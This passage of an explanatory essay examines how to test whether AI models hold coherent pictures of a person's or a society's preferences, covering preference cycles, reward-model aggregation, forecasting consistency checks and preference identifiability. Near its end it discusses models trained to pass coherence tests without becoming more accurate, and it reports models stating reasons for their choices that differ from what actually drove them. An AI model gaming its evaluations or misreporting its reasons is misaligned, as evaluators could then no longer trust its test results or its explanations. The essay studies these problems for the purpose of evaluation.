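*Synthetic Personalities* reports more encouraging results. Its twins of German survey respondents improved steadily with more information, and the best reached a correlation of 0.59 with real differences between people. This may be because the extra information was more closely related to the questions in that survey. Relevance also seemed to matter in Ahn and colleagues' study, where the twins did far better on questions about support for policies than on the rest.

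### Which preferences should an assistant act on?

A survey researcher wants a digital twin to repeat people's mistakes. It is less clear whether a traveller wants the same from an assistant that books her flights, and *Twin-2K-500* raises the question of whether twins should be "improved" humans.

The best argument for acting on her choices as she makes them is that choices alone don't show which one is the mistake. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, reversing any one of these preferences produces a consistent ranking, but each reversal puts a different flight on top. Correcting her therefore requires some other view of what she should want, and the twins show how far that view can be from hers. About 45% of people in *Twin-2K-500* refused a vaccine that had a 5% chance of killing them but would protect them from a flu that had a 10% chance of killing them. Only 4% of their twins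 refused. Some of those people may have miscalculated, but others may think it worse to die from something they chose to do, and an assistant shouldn't remove that value. An apparent inconsistency can also have a reason the assistant doesn't know about, like the adviser's timetable.

However, acting on inconsistent choices can leave a person worse off by her own standards. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) describe the classic *money pump* argument. Tversky's student, holding gamble *e*, might pay a cent to swap it for *d*, then a cent each to move to *c*, *b*, *a* and back to *e*, ending with the gamble she started with and five cents less. A person would probably notice, but software that followed those preferences exactly could repeat the cycle many times a second. People also use assistants partly to avoid mistakes. Someone who misunderstands half the fees on a hotel bill doesn't want an assistant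 that misunderstands them too. Tversky's students believed their preferences were transitive, which suggests they would have wanted to hear about a cycle.

The money pump is a weaker reason for correcting preferences than the argument about fees, because a rule against trading in circles would stop the pump without changing what the assistant believes she wants. If she would change her mind after learning a fact, such as what a fee covers or that 300 minutes is five hours, acting on the corrected choice respects her wishes. When she isn't missing any facts, as with the vaccine, the assistant should follow her choice or ask her.

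Either way, the assistant needs to keep its prediction of what she would choose separate from any correction. If it stores only the corrected version, nobody can check the prediction against her behaviour, and she can't see what the assistant changed. When her choices form a cycle, the assistant can ask her to pick from all three flights at once, since her choices between pairs don't show which of the three she would take.

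## Coherence in a picture of a society's preferences

Clear cycles in one person's preferences are uncommon, but a society's majority choices can form a cycle even if every member is consistent. Suppose a town can spend a grant on a library (A), a park (B) or a swimming pool (C), and three voters rank the options as follows.

| Voter | Ranking | A or B | B or C | C or A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | A | B | A |
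| Second | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Third | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | none | A | B | C |

Two of the three voters prefer the library to the park, two prefer the park to the pool, and two prefer the pool to the library. Social choice theorists, who study how groups combine their members' preferences, call this a *Condorcet cycle*, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) generalizes this to populations of any size made up of these three types of voter, where the majorities form a cycle whenever each type makes up less than half.

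A model that ranks this town's preferences is wrong, because they form a cycle. Transitivity is therefore the wrong test of a model's picture of a society.

How common such cycles are depends on what one counts. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that under a broad family of models of how rankings vary, at least one majority cycle becomes almost certain as the number of options grows. But one cycle among many options may not matter much. If three people rank options at random, any three options have a 1 in 18 chance of forming a majority cycle. Thirty options contain 4,060 groups of three, so on average about 226 groups would form a cycle and the other 94% would not.

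Real groups can have fewer cycles than random rankings would produce. In *TASTE* (2026), designers ranked AI-generated graphics on nine criteria. Random rankings would have produced cycles 21.1% of the time, and the observed rate was at or below that for all nine criteria and significantly below it for four. *TASTE* treats this as evidence that the designers didn't divide into factions, but two opposed factions would never produce a cycle either, because the larger one would win every vote.

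### Majorities that no population could produce

A model can predict a cycle and be right, but it can also predict majorities that are impossible. Let P(A, B) be the predicted share of people who prefer A to B. If everyone has a consistent ranking, then

$$1 \le P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) \le 2$$

One person's ranking can include at most two of these three preferences, because all three together would be a cycle. It must include at least one, because having none of them would be a cycle in the other direction. The sum of the shares is the average number of these preferences per person, so it has to lie between 1 and 2 as well. The town's three shares of 2/3 add up to exactly 2 and pass. Three shares of 0.8 add up to 2.4 and fail. (The upper limit is the same condition that applied to a mixture of orderings inside one model.)

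A sum of 2.4 could be correct if enough people really do have cyclic preferences. Someone with this cycle would hold all three preferences, so at least 40% of the public would need to have it. Individuals rarely show clear cycles, so the problem is much more likely to be in the model's answers.

Three shares can fail the test only if at least one is below 1/3 or above 2/3, and three shares drawn at random between 0 and 1 pass two times out of three. A tester should therefore choose options on which the model predicts large majorities. With up to five options, if every group of three passes, some population of consistent people could produce all the shares. With six or more, the shares must meet further conditions to guarantee this.

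Wasson and colleagues tested whether models' own moral judgments meet the general form of this condition. No study seems to have applied it to a model's predictions about a public.

### Subgroups that don't add up

A second test compares a model's answer about a whole population with its answers about the parts. Suppose 40% of the town's residents rent their homes and 60% own them. A model predicts that 70% of renters and 30% of owners support the park, which implies overall support of

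$$0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.46$$

If the same model estimates that 60% of residents support the park, its answers are incoherent. The tester should state the sizes of the groups in the prompt, because 60% would be the correct total if the model's estimate were based on three-quarters of residents being renters.

*Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) proposes a weaker check that doesn't require the group sizes. The population's answer only has to fall within the range of the groups' answers. Here, 60% would pass because it is between 30% and 70%.

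Overlapping groups need more care because a tester may know how many residents are young and how many are graduates, but not how many are both. Pollsters have the same problem when they estimate local opinion from demographic groups, and *Bounding MrP* (Marbach, 2026) calculates the range of totals that the known figures allow. Suppose half of a town's residents are young and half are graduates. A model predicts 80% support among young graduates, 20% among older non-graduates, and 40% in the other two groups. Overall support must then be between 40% and 50%, so an answer of 60% is incoherent however much the groups overlap.

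Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, ran the adding-up test on GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1, using questions about abortion and unauthorised immigration from a large American election survey. The models answered as people from groups defined by up to four characteristics (sex, race, education and religion), with 395 groups at the finest level. The researchers then combined the groups' answers using the survey's population weights.

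On abortion, the totals depended heavily on how finely Li and colleagues divided the population. When the descriptions included all four characteristics, the most common answer from GPT-4 and the largest Llama was that the law should permit abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. When the descriptions included fewer, the most common answer was that abortion should always be a woman's choice. The answers on immigration were more consistent, but Li and colleagues attribute this to the models assigning nearly everyone the same answer.

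Their results don't prove that the models believed contradictory things about Americans. The researchers measured how likely a model was to give each answer while playing a person, and a model that always gives its best guess will fail this test even if its beliefs are coherent. In the town, such a model would have every renter support the park and every owner oppose it, giving 40% support overall. If asked to play an unspecified resident, it would always oppose the park, because only 46% of residents support it, giving 0% support. Asking the model for percentages avoids this problem. The comparison with prompts that described nobody is even weaker evidence, since those answers may be the model's own views.

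Scoring models by accuracy would encourage this kind of guessing. Li and colleagues calculated how often a model's answer would match that of a random member of the same group. On immigration, GPT-4's population-weighted score was 0.55. A model that reproduced every group's real split would have scored 0.45, and one that always gave the group's most common answer would have scored 0.59.

When the two totals disagree, the one built from subgroups may be better. *Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) describes a study by Wolf and colleagues in which models' estimates for subgroups also failed to add up. When the models played members of the population, totals built from smaller groups often matched real data better than direct estimates. But this doesn't always hold. In the text classification experiments of *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, building answers up through broad categories raised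 one system's accuracy by 21.3 percentage points on one dataset and lowered another's by 22.9.

### One score for a divided public

Reward models also contain a picture of a population's preferences, though they don't output percentages. Their training usually leaves out who made each comparison, an example of what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call *hidden context* in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They proved that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula then ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the share of people who prefer a response to another one, averaged over all the alternatives.

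Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof for the ideal case of unlimited data and a separate score for every response. Let r be the scores, and σ the formula that turns a difference in scores into a probability. Training reaches its best fit when, for every response y,

$$\text{average over } z \text{ of } \sigma(r_y - r_z) = \text{average over } z \text{ of } P(y, z)$$

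The right-hand side is y's Borda count. The left-hand side increases with r_y, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

In the town with three voters, every option wins one comparison with 2/3 of the votes and loses the other with 1/3. All three Borda counts are 1/2, so the scores are equal and the reward model predicts an even split on every pair. These predictions are consistent with each other, but all three are wrong. Liu and colleagues proved that scores can match every majority only when the majorities don't form a cycle, so no other scores would get all three right.

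The model can also get a majority wrong when there is no cycle. Suppose the options are now the library (A), the park (B), and the same park with fewer trees (C), which everyone likes less than B. Of the residents, 60% rank the options A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Comparison | Real share | Share predicted by the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |
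| A over C | 60% | 78% |

The park's Borda count is 0.7, the average of 40% and 100%, while the library's is 0.6. The reward model therefore scores the park above the library. Without the inferior park among the options, it would score the library higher. The same mechanism could explain why, in the earlier experiment, adding a third option to the training data reversed a simulated public's choice between the other two.

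This matters for chatbots because the responses people compare often include several versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near copies. Its guarantee holds only if people are almost indifferent between near copies, which isn't true of the two parks. Someone also has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as copies.

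Comparisons also don't record how much people care. In a hypothetical example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of the students who rate it come from high-income families and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Each low-income student loses much more from this than each high-income student gains. No training method that uses only the comparisons can reliably avoid this, because the same comparisons can come from populations with very different average benefits.

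Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a remedy on a dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others chose the less harmful one. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each response, and a wide range indicates disagreement. A cautious version ranks responses by the low end of the range. The table shows how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards, and how often it scored the more helpful response higher on ordinary prompts.

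| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Picked the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range made the model safer only when the researchers also ranked by the low end of that range. The disagreement here came from two sets of instructions, so it was simpler than disagreement among a real public.

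### When everyone agrees and the score doesn't

A reward model can fail the simplest form of the adding-up test, which requires that if every subgroup prefers one response to another, the whole population does too. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) showed this for models that score a response by a weighted sum of its features. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, extended the result to more flexible formulas, including polynomials of any fixed degree.

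In one example, two-thirds of voters care only about quality x and the rest care only about quality y. In nearly all the training comparisons, the response that is better on x is worse on y by a larger amount. The score −x − y fits these comparisons as well as any score could, because it is higher for the response that is better on x, which the majority prefers. But −x − y is lower for a response that is slightly better on both qualities, even though every voter prefers that response.

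The example is artificial, and Hollender and Kraiczy show that the problem disappears under idealised conditions in which the comparisons cover all directions evenly. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) provide some evidence from real data in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. On a dataset that records each annotator's labels, their method contradicted 16.12% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than ordinary training did. That figure combines both kinds of preference, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training overrides a unanimous view.

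*Nash learning from human feedback* trains one model to predict what share of people prefer one response to another, instead of giving each response a single score. It then trains the chatbot to do as well as possible in those comparisons against any rival. For the three voters, the chatbot would choose each project a third of the time. In the example with two parks, a majority prefers the library to either park, so the chatbot would always choose the library and the 40% who want a park would get nothing.

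A pairwise model like this can represent a Condorcet cycle, but it can also predict shares of 0.8 for all three comparisons in the cycle, which no population of consistent people could produce. A Bradley–Terry reward model can't do this, because its probabilities always match those of some such population. The test that limits the sum of the three shares to 2 would therefore be most useful on pairwise models, though nobody seems to have run it on one.

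### Opinions that change with the format

A model with a coherent picture of a society's preferences should give the same answer to a question about them in any format. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five leading models of the time 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or had the models reply with an option's text instead of its number. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

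The models in that experiment gave their own views, so it isn't direct evidence about how they picture a public's preferences. But the comparison with real differences between countries would work well in a test of those pictures. If reversing the options moves a model's estimate of French opinion by more than France differs from other countries, we can learn little from the estimate about how French opinion is distinctive.

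In another experiment, Khan and colleagues told the models to answer from the perspective of each of 15 countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. The ratio was still 1.94 after a program optimised the prompts using some of the human answers. Some of the distance may come from the format, since a national average usually falls near the middle of a scale, while a model answering as one person has to pick an option.

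### Which opinions go together

A model can correctly predict the average answer to every question and still misrepresent the public. Suppose half of a town's residents support a park and half support cheaper parking. The same half might support both, or each resident might support exactly one. The town would need very different policies in these two cases, even though the average answer to each question would be the same.

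In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reproduce the correlations between people's answers to different survey questions. They used 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. They compared OpinionGPT, a model trained on Reddit posts by members of each group, with a small model prompted to answer as a member of each group. OpinionGPT came closer to the real answers on individual questions, while the prompted model was slightly better at reproducing the correlations. Neither matched the human correlations. The researchers calculated the correlations from the averages of only ten overlapping groups, so the small difference between the methods may not be reliable. Correlations between group averages can also differ from those between individuals.

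Models may have learned more about how attitudes are related than their simulated respondents' answers show. The review of research in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* reports that models predict fairly well how attitudes are associated across a population, but that simulated publics reproduce those correlations poorly. In some simulated publics, opinions are more consistent with one another than real people's are, as is also the case with digital twins of individuals.

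*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares respondents simulated by a language model with a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates artificial answers from the shares and correlations in real survey data. A language model that does no better than the copula on these measures has added nothing to what the survey already showed. The comparison is demanding because the copula starts with human answers to the same questions.

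When a model answers a survey one question at a time and can see its earlier answers, it better reproduces the correlations between answers. But in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), this method usually predicted the share of people choosing each answer less accurately than training on single questions did. The researchers therefore combined two models. One learned the shares for each question, and the other learned from complete questionnaires and generated many artificial ones. They then selected whole questionnaires so that the totals matched the first model's shares, without changing any individual's answers. Totals from this set always add up across subgroups, because they all come from the same simulated people.

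## What passing a coherence test shows

An assistant has predicted a traveller's bookings well and passed several coherence tests. Its developer now has to decide whether to trust it with trips unlike any the traveller has taken. The argument for trusting it more is:

1. Many different pictures of a person's preferences predict her familiar choices equally well.
2. Those pictures disagree about her unfamiliar choices.
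3. If a picture is coherent, its answers about familiar choices limit what it can predict about unfamiliar ones.
4. Coherence tests detect incoherent pictures.
5. So an assistant that passes deserves more trust about unfamiliar choices than its accuracy alone would justify.

The conclusion is true, but the extra trust is small unless the tests also rule out coherent pictures of the wrong preferences.

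### Equally accurate models that disagree

There is good evidence that equally accurate reward models can disagree about new cases. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each combination of task and model size, starting from five networks that differed only in their random starting values and the sample of text they had learned from. When judging summaries, the largest models picked the one people preferred in 71.4% of new pairs on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models from different starting networks each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Some of those responses may have been almost equally good, but the models disagreed more once a language model had been trained to score well on one of them and its responses no longer resembled those in the original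 comparisons.

Such disagreements can have large effects. *R-Align* (2026) took two reward models with similar scores on three benchmarks and used each to train a copy of the same small language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs. One copy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, while the other's average score collapsed. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models trained on identical data gave the same response substantially different scores. The gap between two responses' scores also varied from model to model, so the models' scores differed by more than a constant.

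### How far coherence narrows the possibilities

Coherence lets a developer infer many unchecked answers from a few checked ones. Suppose an assistant compares every pair of 20 flights, estimating how many dollars more one is worth to a traveller than the other. That makes 190 comparisons. If the estimates sum to zero around every cycle, any 19 comparisons that link all the flights determine the rest. If those 19 are right and the traveller's own values fit a utility function, the other 171 are also right.

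Mistakes spread in the same way. If the 19 comparisons form a chain and the middle one is off by $40, every comparison between a flight on one side of it and a flight on the other is also off by $40. All 100 of these answers are wrong, but they don't contradict one another, so a coherence test won't detect the error.

Coherence usually leaves a range of possible choices for options outside the tested set. Suppose a museum visit and a boat trip each cost 1 voucher, and a traveller with 8 vouchers takes four of each. In a second city, a visit costs 1 voucher, a boat trip costs 2, and she has 12 vouchers to spend. She can afford up to six boat trips, but taking more than four would violate GARP, because she could have had four of each again, and the bundle she took instead would have cost less than 8 vouchers in the first city. Any number from zero to four is consistent with her first choice.

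Two utility functions that fit the first choice are

$$U_1 = \min(\text{visits}, \text{trips}), \qquad U_2 = \text{visits} \times \text{trips}$$

Both functions predict equal numbers of visits and trips whenever the prices are equal, so accurate predictions in such cities can't show which function is right. In the new city, the first predicts four of each and the second predicts six visits and three trips. An assistant that used either function would pass any GARP test. Observing her at more varied prices narrows the range of predictions consistent with her choices, and Varian showed how to calculate that range for any purchases that satisfy GARP.

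The tests also miss some incoherence. Random choosers can pass a budget test with many goods, and noise can hide a model's contradictions. Other checks are now too easy. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) checked forecasts for simple logical errors, such as giving bitcoin a higher chance of ending 2026 above $220,000 than above $200,000. Most of the models did extremely well, so these checks can't separate good forecasters from bad ones.

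How much a pass should raise trust depends on how often assistants with the wrong picture also pass. Suppose that among assistants that predict familiar bookings well, half have the right picture, a quarter have a coherent but wrong one, and a quarter have an incoherent one. Every coherent assistant passes, and incoherent ones pass 20% of the time. The share of passing assistants that have the right picture is then

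$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.2} \approx 0.63$$

which is only modestly higher than the original 50%. The coherent but wrong assistants might include one that assumes everyone wants the cheapest flight. If the tester adds separating menus and only 10% of the coherent but wrong assistants still pass, the share rises to 87%. Part of that gain comes from accuracy on harder cases, since the tester has to know roughly what each user would choose.

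### Consistent forecasts and accurate forecasts

The best evidence that coherence is related to accuracy comes from forecasts of events, not from preferences. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked language models for the probabilities of logically related events in separate queries. For example, the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A should equal the chance of both. They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Once the outcomes were known, they calculated each forecaster's *Brier score*, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes.

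The table shows the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score across forecasters. A positive correlation means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Prediction-market questions | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
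| A reworded question gets the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) is the weighted average of its values with and without B | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the relationship. Error rates on a general knowledge test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score, only slightly weaker than those of the combined consistency score. With a second measure of inconsistency, which allows for sampling noise, the combined score had stronger correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. These results come from a small number of models, all from 2024 or earlier.

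The large differences between checks matter for anyone designing a preference test. The weighted-average check, which has the same form as the one proposed earlier for a traveller's type, predicted accuracy on news questions poorly by either measure. One possible reason is that an uninformative forecaster can pass it. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the weighted-average, rewording and negation checks, but fails the check at the top of the table because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

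Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4o mini by adjusting its answers to related questions until they agreed. This made it more consistent on the checks they had adjusted for, but it didn't reliably improve its consistency on other checks or the accuracy of its forecasts. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a small model to forecast events reduced the trader's guaranteed profit by 15% overall, although the model got worse at negation. Learning to forecast therefore seems to make a model somewhat more consistent, but forcing its answers to agree doesn't produce good forecasts.

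### Learning from consistent shoppers

A study of purchases, Aguiar and Kashaev's *GARP-EFM* (2026), comes closer to preferences. They used Chronos-2, an Amazon model that predicts how series of numbers will continue and isn't a language model, and trained it further on simulated consumers whose purchases satisfied GARP. They then tested it on data from an investment experiment in which 154 real people each divided a budget among three assets at 50 different sets of prices. The model was given each person's first 35 choices and the future prices, and predicted what the person would choose next.

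The extra training reduced prediction error by 31% for the next choice and by 17% to 18% over the next 5, 10 or 15 choices. Only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP themselves, so learning from consistent shoppers helped predict inconsistent ones. Over ten choices, predictions improved for 121 people and got worse for 33. Predictions were better for people whose choices were closer to satisfying GARP, with a correlation of 0.46 between the CCEI and prediction quality.

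This doesn't show that consistency caused the improvement. The simulated shoppers also spent their entire budgets and faced prices like those in the experiment, so the model could have learned a lot about budgets from shoppers who violated GARP. Aguiar and Kashaev compared their model with the original Chronos-2 and with random purchases, but not with a version trained on inconsistent shoppers. They point out that one could test the model's own predictions against GARP. That test would show whether the training had made its picture of preferences coherent or only more accurate.

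### From stated preferences to behaviour

Two other studies tested whether coherent answers predict how a model behaves elsewhere. Both examined the model's own preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about its picture of a user's preferences.

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five leading models which of 72 possible recipients of donations they preferred. They compared rankings built from pairwise choices with rankings that the models gave directly for 36 of the recipients, and the correlations were 0.91 to 0.92. In separate queries, they then looked for signs of these preferences in three kinds of behaviour:

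- **Advice.** When a user asked which of two recipients to donate to, the models' advice followed their own preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.
- **Reading questions.** The models answered yes-or-no questions about a passage, and were told that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. For the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy ranged only from 88.9% to 89.5%.
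- **Longer tasks.** On tasks that required web searches or computer security skills, the researchers found no effect, though they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

The models' consistent preferences predicted their answers to a very similar question but were of little use in predicting their performance on other tasks. A model can coherently prefer one charity and still work equally hard for all of them. Agreement between two ways of asking about preferences is therefore evidence mainly about answers to similar questions.

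*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compares the reasons models give with the reasons their choices imply. Four models, each with and without extended reasoning, chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, such as safety, and the models also named the attribute that had mattered most. Freedman and Toni fitted a formula to each model's choices on 400 problems and used it to predict its choices on 100 others. The formula predicted 80.4% of the choices, but the models named the attribute it ranked as most influential only 61.0% of the time.

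Some of these mismatches occurred when two attributes had nearly equal influence. When one attribute clearly had the most influence, the mismatch rate was only 11%. When the formula and the model disagreed, the formula was often the better guide to what had driven the choice. The researchers removed attributes from the options in 314 mismatches, and removing the attribute identified by the formula changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named.

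More consistent answers weren't more accurate explanations. When the models scored how decisive each attribute was, the top-scoring attribute changed less across repeated and reordered questions than the one they named directly. But it matched the formula's attribute about as often, at 56% compared with 57%. An assistant could give a stable description of what a traveller wants while its recommendations depend on something else. A tester should therefore check whether the description and the recommendations agree, as well as whether each is consistent.

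### When behaviour doesn't reveal what someone wants

An assistant that corrects a traveller's mistakes needs to know which of her choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that her behaviour alone can't settle this. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action to her, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. A pair explains her behaviour π if

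$$p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose a traveller always books the cheapest flight. At least three pairs explain this.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Low fares | She picks the flight that suits her best |
| High fares | She picks the flight that suits her worst |
| Nothing in particular | She books the cheapest flight whatever she wants |

The proof shows that, for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the reward. Watching a person for longer doesn't help identify their reward function, because the proof assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

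The second explanation sounds absurd, and one might hope to reject it because it is more complicated. But let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

so reversing both her wants and her way of choosing gives the same behaviour, and the description becomes only slightly longer. A preference for simple explanations therefore gives almost no reason to think that she likes low fares rather than high ones.

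Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than one like the last row of the table, because human biases are so varied. This argument is weaker, because human behaviour is complicated too, and a reasonable account of someone's wants and errors might be the shortest way to generate everything she does. Even then, the reversed explanation would be almost as short.

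All three explanations predict the same bookings, so a developer can predict what the traveller will book without choosing between them, and no coherence test on those predictions can tell them apart. To act on what she wants, a developer has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must already share such assumptions. For example, if the traveller says that she misread a fare, a developer would normally believe her. Her remark is also behaviour, so the assumption that it is sincere has to come from outside the data.

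### Can choices contradict each other?

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as the chooser's goals, values or norms.

*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) discusses two of Amartya Sen's examples. In the first, a dinner guest who can take the last apple or nothing politely takes nothing, but if there are two apples, she takes one. Adding an apple has reversed her choice between an apple and nothing, which violates menu independence, but her behaviour is not odd. In the second, someone would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the extra option has changed what they believe about the acquaintance.

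For cases like the apple, Bossert and Suzumura propose stating the norm and then testing as before. The tester lists the options the norm forbids on each menu and checks that the person chooses the best of the rest. The norm forbids taking the last apple, so the tester can't tell from the guest's refusal whether she likes apples, and her two choices are consistent.

But the tester has to state the norm in advance. Their method allows any norm that leaves at least one option on each menu, including one that forbids everything except what the person chose. With that norm, any choices would pass. A test of an assistant should therefore describe the traveller's manners and other constraints in the prompt, before the assistant makes any choices for her.

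Sen's objection applies much less to tests that ask for probabilities, because a prediction, unlike choosing an apple, is a statement, and statements can contradict each other. When an assistant's probabilities for two flights add up to 110%, as in the earlier betting example, no fact about the traveller's values can make both right.

### Training a model to pass

A developer can also train a model on the tests, which makes a pass weaker evidence. In the earlier example, incoherent assistants passed 20% of the time. If training on the test raised that figure to 100% without correcting their pictures of the traveller, every assistant would pass. Of the passing assistants, 50% would then have the right picture, the same share as before the test.

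Training of this kind might still improve a model, but the developer can no longer use the same test to find out. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy consistency checks without becoming more accurate, and suggest having an adversary write new checks that the model is likely to fail. A simpler precaution is to keep some kinds of check out of training. Their experiment with GPT-4o mini suggests that this can work, because making the model consistent on one check didn't reliably improve its consistency on the others.

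The same reasoning applies to the model in *GARP-EFM*. Its training data all satisfied GARP, so predictions that also satisfied GARP would be weak evidence that the model understood the real consumers. Its accuracy on their purchases is better evidence, because none of those purchases were in the training data.
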